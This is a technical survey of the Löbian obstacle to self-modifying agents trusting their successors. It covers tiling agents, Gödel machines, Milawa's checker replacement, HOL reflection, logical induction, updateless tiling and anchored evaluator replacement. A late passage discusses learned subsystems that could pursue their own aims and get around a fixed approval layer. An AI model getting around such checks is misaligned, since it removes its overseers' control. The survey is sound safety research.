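| If the candidate fails | Keep the baseline policy | Take the fallback action |
| Source of candidates | A search using logged data | The suggester |
| Condition for acceptance | The test or bound certifies no loss | T proves that there is no loss |
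| Why the certificate can be relied on | People prove that the bound is valid | People believe that T is sound |

In both designs, the reason in the last row comes from people outside the system. The program that tests delivery policies compares an estimate with a threshold without proving Hoeffding's inequality. Likewise, the faulty proof for Soft-SPIBB was never part of the program.

Now suppose the agent wants to install a successor of the same design, with a new suggester and a new fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares list what T has to prove:

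- The action really does install the successor.
- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the present one.
- The successor will do at least as well as its own fallback policy.

The first two are facts about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves them. The third is the argument that people used to justify the original design. The successor takes either its fallback action or an action that T proves is at least as good. To complete this argument inside T, the agent needs the principle that if T proves an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.

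By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every available action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst possible policy. If the fallback is P0, which has a return of 0.50, T would have to prove that P2, which has a return of 0.35, does at least as well.

The obstacle applies only if the successor may act on any proof it finds in T. If the successor instead accepts policies by one fixed statistical test, the test's validity is an ordinary mathematical claim that T may well prove. For example, T can prove that a test based on Hoeffding's inequality wrongly accepts a policy with probability at most δ when the data meet certain conditions. The successor would then be limited to that test, and the agent would still need evidence that the data meet those conditions.

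Engineers can also let people, rather than the agent, judge the proof system. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and large language models makes programs that inspect and modify themselves worth revisiting. If every modification must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even though its code changes. Such a program doesn't have to prove its own proof system sound as long as people choose that system and the program can't modify the proof checker. The difficulty returns if the program can modify the checker.

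*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects more radically that the obstacle rests on a confusion about where an agent's trust lies. It argues that an agent that acts on conclusions in a logic L must already believe that L is sound. This belief is "metalogical", meaning that the agent holds it without proving it in L. On this view, it therefore extends to proofs in L from any source, including other agents, and the obstacle disappears.

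This describes how people use formal theories, and it would let an agent act on a successor's proofs in L. But a successor of the same kind would also use its metalogical belief when deciding whether to build its own successor. That decision would depend on both L and the belief that L is sound, while the first agent's belief covers only L. To approve the decision, the first agent would need a further belief that the combined system is sound, and so on for each generation.

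### Weaker theories for each successor

Löb's theorem doesn't stop a theory from proving reflection principles for a weaker one. An obvious escape is therefore to start with a strong theory and give each successor a slightly weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest version, which they credit to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be ZFC, and build each further theory from the one before:

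Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ plus every axiom of the form "for every number x, if Tₙ proves φ(x), then φ(x)"

An agent that uses T₇ can prove that T₆'s conclusions are true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite by the same argument.

Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only delays this. The theory T_ω combines all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses any Tₙ, but it has to choose a particular n. If it chooses a million, only a million rewrites remain. Mathematicians can continue past ω with larger infinite ordinals, which number the positions that come after all the finite ones. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain runs out wherever it starts. The *Walkthrough* says the agent has a finite "telomere", after the ends of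 chromosomes that shorten as cells divide.

The Statistical Gödel Machine also gives its agent a limited budget, in this case a 5% chance of error. The agent can divide that budget into infinitely many ever-smaller shares, which is impossible with the steps of a descending chain.

Each successor also loses some mathematical ability. The *Walkthrough* illustrates this with the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules. Every strategy eventually wins. PA proves this for each particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. PA together with the reflection principles for PA proves it for all heights, because it can prove that PA has a proof for each height and conclude that those proofs are right.

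An agent that moved from the stronger theory to PA would therefore lose the general result. A delivery agent with a weaker theory might have to reject an improvement that its predecessor would have accepted. Its do-no-worse guarantee would still hold, but it would have fewer ways to improve. Researchers have since found more elaborate sequences of theories that continue indefinitely, but these also have restrictions.

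### The danger of trusting too much

One can extend T with an axiom that states the missing reflection principle for the extended theory's own proofs, but by Löb's theorem the resulting theory proves every statement. Its certificates therefore guarantee nothing, and an agent that used it could justify any action.

Fallenstein and Soares show that too much trust also goes wrong in an argument that doesn't mention formal proofs. Suppose an agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons like this:

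1. Suppose I wait now.
2. At the next step, I will either press the button or have found a good argument that it will get pressed later anyway.
3. Either way, the button will get pressed.
4. So it is fine to wait.

The situation never changes, so the agent reaches the same conclusion at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The agent justifies each decision by assuming that the next one is sound, and no step requires it to press the button.

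An agent that uses ZFC avoids this paradox if its fallback is to press the button. It can't prove that its later reasoning is sound, so it can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing, and it presses. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox here, so any way of removing the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the same dilemma, in which the strongest ways of giving an agent trust in its successors are inconsistent, while weaker ones can let it put things off forever.

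The paradox also suggests that the problem isn't limited to formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares mention a system by Paul Christiano and others that replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the obstacle, but it has nearly the same procrastination problem.

### The Gödel machine's target theorem

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was designed a decade before the paper on tiling agents, and it seems to do what the obstacle rules out. The machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher, which looks for a new program and a proof of a "target theorem" about it. In simplified form, the target theorem is

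u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

where u is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. Schmidhuber also gives a version with ≥ in place of >, which makes it a do-no-worse condition.

The right-hand side includes everything the machine might find if it kept looking, so a proof of the target theorem shows that switching now is better than waiting for an even better program. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted change globally optimal, though this optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the original way of searching for proofs.

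The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial software, rewards, environment and utility function, along with standard axioms for logic, arithmetic and probability. It may rewrite nearly all of its software, including the proof searcher, and may change its axioms, for instance by adding theorems that follow from them. It can replace its utility function or its target theorem only if the change is an improvement under its present utility function.

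The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms would prove every target theorem, so the machine would accept any rewrite for which it found such a proof. But even consistent axioms can prove false theorems. A consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove a false claim that a finite calculation could settle, since it also proves the right answer, but it can prove other false claims, as PA with its extra false axiom does. The axioms about the environment can also be wrong. "The van's brakes never fail" is consistent with the laws of arithmetic, and a machine with that axiom could prove that driving faster is safe.

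### Whether the Gödel machine meets the obstacle

Schmidhuber argues that the target theorem already accounts for the risk that a first rewrite could lead to harmful later ones, because the machine carries out the first rewrite only if it is provably useful given all the later changes it makes possible. He concludes that a single proof covers every level of self-modification.

This shows what a proof of the target theorem would establish, but leaves open whether the machine can find one. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle applies to Gödel machines as well. In their example, the machine will by default become another Gödel machine, G, with the same proof searcher, but it considers becoming G′, which has a slightly different one. To approve G′, it has to prove that G′ will earn at least as much utility as G. The natural argument is that G′ will make only changes that G′ has proved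 useful. To complete this argument, the machine needs to show that what G′ proves is true, but Löb's theorem prevents this if G′ uses the same axioms.

The two positions are compatible. Under the assumptions of Schmidhuber's theorem, any rewrite the machine accepts is good. The obstacle limits how many good rewrites the machine can accept, and a machine that never rewrites itself would satisfy the optimality theorem trivially. This limit is more striking than the general one, that the machine can't use improvements it can't prove, because it applies to rewrites that the machine's designers could justify in a few lines.

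A machine can justify some rewrites without the argument that Löb's theorem blocks. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the short time the change takes. If the faster searcher finds the same proofs in the same order, the machine can compare the two programs directly. Both will make the same choices, but the faster one will make them sooner, so the machine needs to show only that acting sooner does no harm, not that the proofs are true.

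This comparison fails if the new searcher tries proofs in a different order, because it may find different rewrites and make different choices. Schmidhuber expects changes of this kind, such as new probabilities for which proof techniques to try first. Adding theorems as axioms wouldn't help either, because "everything these axioms prove is true" isn't a theorem that follows from them.

Giving up proofs altogether can even be easier for the machine to justify. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, such as pressing a lever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It can predict exactly what the resulting program will do, so the obstacle doesn't arise. A successor that keeps looking for improvements is much harder to approve, because the machine can't predict which proofs it will find.

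### Limited computing time

Real agents search for proofs with limited time and memory, while □φ refers to proofs of any length. One might hope that accounting for these limits removes the obstacle.

For any particular length limit n and sentence φ, T proves □ₙφ → φ, where □ₙφ means that T has a proof of φ with at most n symbols. There are finitely many strings of that length or shorter, so T can check them all. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the implication follows. If none is, T proves that □ₙφ is false, and the implication holds trivially.

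The drawback is that this argument is very long. With an alphabet of ten symbols and n = 100, it has to cover more than 10¹⁰⁰ strings. Shorter arguments exist, but for some φ they too must get longer as n increases. An agent with a large limit could approve a successor with a much smaller one, which could then approve a successor with an even smaller limit. This is the descending chain again, except that the agent runs out of computing time instead of logical strength.

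An agent could avoid such a long check if it had one general proof that covered every sufficiently large limit. In 2016, the mathematician Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that limits this approach. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a proof-length limit that grows fast enough as k increases. Then:

If T proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all sufficiently large k, then T proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k.

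Suppose k is a successor's computing budget, f(k) is the length of the longest proof it can use, and p(k) says that a certain route is safe for a successor with that budget. If a single proof in T showed that successors with large budgets could rely on their proofs of p(k), T would also prove that the route is safe for every successor with a large enough budget. If T is sound and the route is unsafe for arbitrarily large budgets, no such general proof exists. The agent would have to approve each budget separately, which takes more work as the budget grows.

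Critch's theorem also implies that some simple programs will cooperate with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such program reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, with at most k symbols, that the opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects. Let p(k) be the statement that this program cooperates with an exact copy of itself. If p(k) has a proof with at most k symbols, the program will find it and cooperate, so T proves □ₖ p(k) → p(k) for every k. By Critch's theorem, T proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k, so the two copies cooperate, although neither has any prior reason to trust the other.

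## Conditions under which a changed verifier can be trusted

An agent that wants a faster proof checker doesn't have to prove that everything the new one accepts is true. It can settle for a weaker claim, that the old checker could also have proved everything the new one accepts. Write □φ for "the old checker accepts some proof of φ" and □′φ for the same statement about the new checker. The two claims, for every φ, are

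- □′φ → φ
- □′φ → □φ

If both checkers use the same theory, Löb's theorem prevents that theory from proving the first claim for every φ, unless it proves every statement. The second claim only compares two programs. To prove it in the old theory, one can describe a procedure that turns any proof the new checker accepts into one the old checker accepts. The second claim doesn't imply that φ is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out proving it. Logicians call such a change conservative because it adds no theorems.

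The same idea works for statistical tests. If a new test accepts a candidate only when the old test would accept it on the same data, it can't make wrong acceptances more common. An agent that wants to lower the required confidence from 95% to 60% can't prove that its new test meets this condition. With 10,000 test parcels, P1's lower bound under the 95% test was 0.470, so the agent kept P0. Under the 60% test, the margin would shrink from 0.110 to 0.061 and the agent would accept P1. P1 is better than P0, so the conservative rule would block a helpful change in this case.

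This works only if the agent's design includes a rule to install a new checker whenever the old one has proved the conservative claim. The agent in the previous section tried to prove that its successor's actions are safe. With the conservative claim, it can prove only that those actions would have passed its own test. People who believe that this test is sound can conclude that the actions are safe, and they can build the rule into the agent.

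Those people need to believe that the old theory is sound, not just consistent. PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, and therefore that every statement has a proof. So it also proves that a checker that accepts everything accepts only provable statements, and an agent that used this theory could install that checker.

### A theorem prover that replaces its own checker

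Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe a working program of this kind. Milawa has a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. About half of it is a simple proof checker, which compares every step of a proof with the basic rules of the logic. A command called "switch" replaces this checker with one that the user has written. The kernel carries out the command only if the user has already proved a "fidelity claim", which in simplified form is:

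Whenever the new checker accepts a proof, the original checker accepts some proof of the same conclusion.

For example, the original checker has no rule for getting from "A or B" to "B or A". But it has one rule that gives "not-A or A", and another, called cut, that combines this with "A or B" to give "B or A". A new checker can accept the swap as a single step, because a short program can always write out the missing steps. To prove the fidelity claim, the user proves that this program's output always passes the original checker and ends in "B or A".

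Milawa replaces its checker ten times at startup. The Level 2 checker adds 26 simple rules, including the swap, and the Level 11 checker accepts a sequence of automated proof techniques as one step. The current checker has to accept the proof of each fidelity claim, but the claim always refers to the original checker. The claims also allow no tolerance, so the small losses that built up in the medical software simulations can't occur here.

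Davis and Myreen built a proof of the same theorem at each level. The table gives four of the results. A cons is an ordered pair, the basic unit of Lisp data structures.

| Level | Time to build the proof (seconds) | Size (million conses) | Time to check it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 5 | 2,157 | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 8 | 691 | 171 | 1,430 |
| 11 | 8 | 27 | 163 |

At Level 1, the attempt failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. The Level 11 checker can't prove any theorem that Level 1 couldn't in principle, but it can prove many whose proofs would be too long for Level 1 in practice. An agent with limited memory could benefit greatly from such a change. Unlike an agent with a descending chain of theories, it also wouldn't run out of changes, because every checker in the sequence works for the same theory.

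The fidelity claim doesn't ensure that a new checker is useful. Davis and Myreen point out that it would be safe to install one that accepts no proofs. Milawa would then never accept a false statement, but it also couldn't prove the fidelity claim for a better checker. To avoid losing abilities, an agent would need a second proof, showing that the new checker still accepts everything the old one did. Milawa's levels are designed to accept all lower-level steps, although the kernel doesn't require this.

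A chain of fidelity claims can be trusted only if the original checker can. Davis and Myreen therefore used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows that logic, and that the software running the kernel executes it correctly. The third proof matters because a fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, while the computer runs machine code. If the two differed, a correct proof could lead the kernel to install a faulty checker. The result still depends on the correctness of HOL4, the processor model, the hardware, and a small unverified program that allocates memory and handles input and output.

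### Stronger assumptions

HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL4 uses a stronger logic. That logic, higher-order logic (HOL), allows statements about all functions and all sets of objects, as well as about all objects. An agent that already uses HOL for its own proofs would need something even stronger to justify trusting them.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, add an assumption from set theory, the existence of a large cardinal. This is an infinite size so great that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove that anything has it. With this assumption, they build a model of HOL inside HOL, which is a collection of sets in which all of HOL's axioms hold. They then obtain the reflection principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in three steps:

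1. If HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model, because HOL's rules preserve truth.
2. The construction ensures that φ means the same inside the model as outside it.
3. Therefore φ is true.

This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the extended theory justifies trust only in the proofs of plain HOL, which lacks the extra assumption. An agent whose theory assumes one large cardinal can approve a successor whose theory assumes none, which is one step down a descending chain of theories. Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method with an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and use this to implement "model polymorphism", in which a statement isn't tied to one particular model.

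They also wanted to identify the practical difficulties. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the most important one, which the earlier theory hadn't made obvious, came from HOL's polymorphism, the feature that lets one theorem cover objects of many types. The next goal was to build toy models of agents inside HOL.

The extra strength a system needs depends on what it has to certify. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison used the HOL Light prover to verify a detailed but imperfect model of its own core, which is about 400 lines of code. Benzmüller and Kirchner explain in *HOL in HOL* (2026) that he did this twice. Full HOL Light was enough to certify the core without its axiom of infinity, but to certify the core with that axiom, he also had to assume that a large universe of sets exists.

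Benzmüller and Kirchner locate this boundary more precisely for a simplified version of HOL. Without an axiom of infinity, the logic has a model with one individual and two truth values. This model has four functions from truth values to truth values and finitely many functions of every other type. The rules preserve truth in this model and a contradiction is false in it, so the logic can't prove a contradiction. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out this consistency proof because a logic with such a small model can't express arithmetic.

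One can even add infinitely many axioms, "there are at least n individuals" for each n. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and some finite model satisfies those. But a single axiom can also require infinitely many individuals, by saying that some function never sends two individuals to the same one and misses at least one individual. Adding 1 does this on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but no function on a finite set can. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue that plain HOL can't prove the logic consistent once it has both this axiom and an axiom of choice.

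The stronger assumption is modest by the standards of set theory. Every collection in their model lies within finitely many steps of the whole numbers, where each step takes all subsets of a set. But they prove only that the logic is consistent relative to set theory. An agent that relied on this result would have to trust set theory and would still need evidence for any axioms about vans and roads.

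### Probabilities in place of proofs

Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning (cited in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). Reasoning probabilistically therefore removes the obstacle posed by the theorem, but doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to trust its successor.

In the same year, Paul Christiano and three colleagues proved a positive result about self-reference. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent theory with arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Christiano and his colleagues replaced truth with probability. They proved that one can assign a probability P to every sentence, including sentences about P, so that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

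if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

An agent with these probabilities is certain of every such fact about them. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be 1. The agent is then wrongly certain that P(G) is less than 1, but it is also certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, so its error is smaller than any positive fraction.

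This solves the problem of self-reference, but the agent can't be certain of the principle it obeys. If it were, it could repeat the argument about G. It is already certain that P(G) is less than 1, so it would conclude that P(G) equals 1 and contradict itself. It therefore can't simply use the principle as a premise when it reasons about a successor with the same probabilities. Demski and colleagues also note that no real computer could reason this way. The procrastination problem largely remains.

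### An agent's trust in its later beliefs

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method that a computer could in principle run. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical and other sentences and revises them each day as it computes more. The probabilities can be thought of as market prices, and by definition no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

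Their self-trust theorem concerns a sentence φₙ that the inductor considers on day n, and the probability it will give that sentence on a later day f(n). In simplified notation, for a threshold p,

Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) · I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ] ≳ p · Eₙ[ I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ]

Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if not. I is a softened indicator that equals 0 if the later probability is p or less and rises smoothly to 1 as that probability goes slightly above p. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks towards zero as n grows.

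Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right shows that if the inductor learned on day n that its later probability for φₙ would be above 0.8, it would then give φₙ a probability of at least about 0.8. This is close to the total trust that an agent needs in a new world model, but it applies to sentences one at a time and only in the long run.

The trust condition uses a softened indicator because a sharp threshold would make it fail for sentences like "on day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be at most 0.5". If the later probability were above 0.5, the sentence would be false, so an inductor given that information should assign it a probability below 0.5. In practice, the later probability ends up extremely close to 0.5, where the softened indicator gives it little weight.

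This theorem falls short of a guarantee for self-modification in several ways. It doesn't specify how long the shortfall takes to become small, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm, so it gives no reason to trust a different program. It also covers beliefs but not actions, so an agent whose inductor completely trusts its later beliefs about icy roads could still be better off with a different way of making decisions.

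### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues define trust directly in terms of decisions. An agent at one moment trusts itself at a later moment if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify its later self. A set of properties tiles, for a given set of modifications that could remove those properties, if the agent at every moment trusts itself at every later moment.

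Ordinary agents can fail this condition even if their utility function never changes. Suppose a being called Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is just a loss of $10, so an agent that updates on this fact refuses. The earlier agent would want to modify the later one so that it pays. (Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this case, because their environments can't react to the agent's program.)

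Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. An agent that follows it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. Its first version, UDT 1.0, decides separately for each observation o:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E_p[ u | π*(o) = a ]

Here p is the agent's prior (its probabilities before it observes anything), u is its utility, and π* is its policy. The later version, UDT 1.1, instead chooses the whole policy at once, specifying a response to every possible observation.

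For UDT 1.1, tiling is easy to prove. A self-modification forces the agent to respond in certain ways later. For any policy that includes self-modifications, another policy without them produces the same outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour, so the two policies are equally good and the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying one. They find this result unsatisfying because a powerful agent can't realistically plan every response in advance, and an agent that did so would never have to trust a later decision.

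UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but the choices it makes at different times may not be coordinated. Suppose an agent presses either a green or a red button, loses its memory, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it pressed red the first time is more than 2/3, it will press red again, although pressing green both times would have been better. Such an agent would have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

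Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its single actions is too. They then admit that their result relies too heavily on this assumption, and their final theorem replaces it with a more detailed set of assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response isn't a further self-modification |
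| Fine-grained fairness | Installing a response is worth exactly as much as giving that response without installing it |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values "whatever the best joint plan prescribes" at least as highly as the best plan it can specify |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the best response to a situation, considered alone, is also part of the best joint plan |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, but it needn't know which actions will result |

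Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Consider a delivery agent at the depot that could install a fixed rule for driving on ice. The proof goes as follows:

1. By fairness, installing the rule is worth the same as leaving the depot normally and then driving on ice as the rule prescribes.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best combination of a departure and a response to ice.
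3. By faith in joint argmax, that combination is worth no more than the best departure given that the agent will respond to ice in whatever way the best combination prescribes.
4. By action coordination, this is the response the agent would choose if it considered the ice by itself.
5. The agent already knows that it will choose this response, so step 3 is just the value of its best ordinary departure.

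Installing the rule is therefore no better than leaving without it. The agent concludes this without working out what it will do on ice, which is what Vingean reflection was meant to allow.

The theorem assumes the same prior and utility function in every decision and limits each modification to a single response. Replacing E1 with E2, or installing a more lenient verifier, would usually change many responses at once, so the theorem doesn't cover these changes. Demski and colleagues expect that a considerably weaker limit would suffice, but that some limit will still be necessary, at least for agents that learn from experience. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences.

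They also point out that faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption, like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations, which raises the self-reference problems that Christiano and his colleagues studied. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches.

To make the results more realistic, Demski and colleagues want to use something like logical induction for the agent's beliefs, but this conflicts with updateless reasoning. An updateless agent decides by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs may be nearly arbitrary. The agent should rely on later calculations when that helps. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent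 should use them, and pay only if its probability of heads is below 10/11. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations like these practice tosses, but they offer only conjectures about how.

### Logics without full introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) keeps all-or-nothing belief but gives up positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A. This principle matches the third fact in the proof of Löb's theorem, that if a theory proves A, it also proves that it proves A. Ahrenbach shows that the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief contain or imply positive introspection. These logics also require knowledge to be true or beliefs to be consistent, and combining either requirement with positive introspection leads to a contradiction if the agent can reason about self-referential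 sentences.

He proposes two logics without positive introspection. In the first, an agent believes something only if, as far as it believes, it might know it; in the second, only if, as far as it knows, it might know it. Either agent can be wrong about what it knows and needn't regard all its beliefs as knowledge, which seems reasonable for a cautious agent.

However, removing positive introspection isn't enough to keep the knowledge part of these logics consistent. Both logics keep the rules that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Let S be the sentence "the agent doesn't know S". If the agent knew S, S would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know S, so S is true. But this argument proves S, so the agent knows S, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential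 sentences, but allowing S makes his logics inconsistent.

This argument doesn't affect a logic of belief alone, since beliefs can be false. But an agent that relies on formal proofs in PA or a stronger theory can't drop the third fact, because it holds in all such theories. Ahrenbach's approach might help describe an agent's ordinary beliefs, but it doesn't provide a new way to approve a proof checker.

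### Whether the problem matters in practice

Researchers disagree about whether designers of real AI systems would ever need results like these. Sceptics point out that the agent can choose to propose changes that are easy to verify. For example, a delivery agent could sort all possible situations into a few hundred classes and list every transition between them that might happen under a new policy. A computer can then check whether any path leads to a class that contains an accident. If the list includes some impossible transitions, the check may reject a safe policy, but it won't accept a dangerous one. Engineers routinely use methods like this on complicated programs, even though no method works for every program.

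Defenders of the research agree that an agent can demand a proof for every change and do without improvements it can't prove, but they worry about long chains of successors. The first agent may be able to check every transition of the second, but not of the millionth, so it needs the kind of general argument that Löb's theorem blocks.

One reply is to keep the top level fixed. Milawa's kernel never changes its rule for installing a checker, yet the prover became far more capable. Similarly, designers could keep fixed the part of an AI system that approves changes, or the general form of its learning algorithm, and let everything below it improve. The agent would then never have to judge a replacement for the top level, though people could still replace that level from outside.

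This works best if people understand the parts below the fixed level well enough to know that those parts can't get around it. A large learned system may contain processes that pursue their own aims, including aims about how the system should change. A proof that the learning algorithm will eventually settle on good behaviour wouldn't help much if settling took longer than the system's useful life. On this view, designers should make safety measures that the system has no wish to remove, even if they don't intend to let it modify itself.

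A second reply is that later systems can solve the problem. Paul Christiano has argued that a reasoner as capable as a person would decide whether to trust its successors in the same way it makes other decisions under uncertainty. If so, AI researchers will probably solve the problem while building such a reasoner, or could safely leave it to the reasoner. People already decide whether to trust colleagues, students and their own future selves without proof that any of them reason soundly. An agent that cares about the right things has as much reason as its designers to be careful about its successors.

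However, someone has to trust that agent first. If its judgement is slightly unreliable, it may make a mistake about the next system that is hard to reverse and that later systems inherit. Small risks also add up over a long chain of changes. To keep the total risk over a million changes to 1%, divided equally, each change can carry a risk of at most one in 100 million. Defenders of the proof-based approach doubt that ordinary human judgement can be this reliable, and think that something like formal proof may be the only way to achieve it.

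In the sample-size formula for the Statistical Gödel Machine, with a 10% miss rate, reducing the allowed error rate from 5% to one in 100 million requires only about 3.2 times as many observations. But more data reduces only the risk that comes from limited data, and can't make up for a mistaken premise. The proof for Soft-SPIBB contained an error for three years. If a designer thinks there is a 1% chance of a similar error in the argument for a test, the real risk is far higher than one in 100 million. Formal proofs reduce this risk but don't remove it, because people still have to choose the right axioms and state the right theorem.

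Demski and colleagues replace proofs with expected utility, which partly accommodates the sceptics because an agent no longer has to prove that every action is safe. They keep the defenders' main requirement, that an agent should be able to trust successors whose actions it can't predict. Today's self-improving systems provide little evidence for either side, since most have never had to decide whether to trust a new evaluation criterion.

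## Judging new evaluators against a fixed outside standard

The Red Queen Gödel Machine has to decide many times in a single run whether to adopt a new evaluator. It scores each evaluator on an anchor, a standard outside the self-modification loop, instead of requiring a proof.

Iacob and colleagues designed the system partly for tasks without a benchmark, such as writing scientific papers. No automatic test can measure whether a new paper is good, but there are records of which past papers human reviewers accepted. The researchers can therefore test a reviewing agent on those records and let it grade the paper-writing agent.

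### How an evaluator gets replaced

The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace contains task agents, evaluators and a "meta-agent" that edits the code, including its own. The search proceeds in stretches called epochs:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which grades all the task agents for the whole epoch.
2. Meta-agents create new versions of the task agents and of the evaluators. The system scores the new evaluators on the anchor, for example 100 papers with known decisions.
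3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the highest anchor score wins. The current evaluator stays if there is a tie.
4. If a new evaluator wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and freezes the winner for the next epoch.

The score in step 3 is cautious. If an evaluator judged S anchor items correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of the Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how likely each possible true success rate is, given those results. An evaluator with 8 correct judgements out of 10 scores about 0.53, and one with 80 out of 100 about 0.725, so a few lucky answers aren't enough for an evaluator to win.

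Each record lists the evaluators that affected it, and in step 4 the system deletes only the records that list the old evaluator. It keeps the papers, the code, and the scores from ordinary software tests.

Suppose the delivery agent replaces E1 with E2 but keeps P1's old score of 0.58 from E1. When it scores P0 under E2, it gets 0.60 and concludes that P0 is better than P1, although both evaluators rank P1 higher. If the agent erases the old score and grades P1 again under E2, it gets 0.70 and ranks the two policies correctly.

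The system regrades old work only when the search returns to it, because regrading everything after each replacement would require many evaluations. It also doubles the distance between checkpoints each time, which limits regrading to twice the number of evaluations in the whole search. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the amount of regrading could grow with the square of that number.

### What a replacement can lose

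Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the anchor and b(e) the system's estimate of it. Suppose every estimate is within η of the exact score. Then:

1. Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η, because the estimate is at most η too high.
2. b(new) ≥ b(old), because the new evaluator won the comparison.
3. b(old) ≥ Q(old) − η, because the estimate is at most η too low.

Together these give

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With η = 0.02, for example, the old evaluator might have an exact score of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.78, while the new one has an exact score of 0.77 and an estimate of 0.79. The new evaluator is chosen because its estimate is higher, although its exact score on the anchor is 0.03 lower, which is within the limit of 0.04.

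If the estimates are exact (η = 0), every replacement raises the anchor score. On an anchor of 100 equally weighted items, each replacement then adds at least 0.01, so there can be at most 100 replacements. If the system makes new, inexact estimates at each checkpoint, the losses can add up to 2η per replacement. If the system instead keeps each evaluator's first estimate, the current evaluator's estimate never falls, so the whole sequence loses at most 2η.

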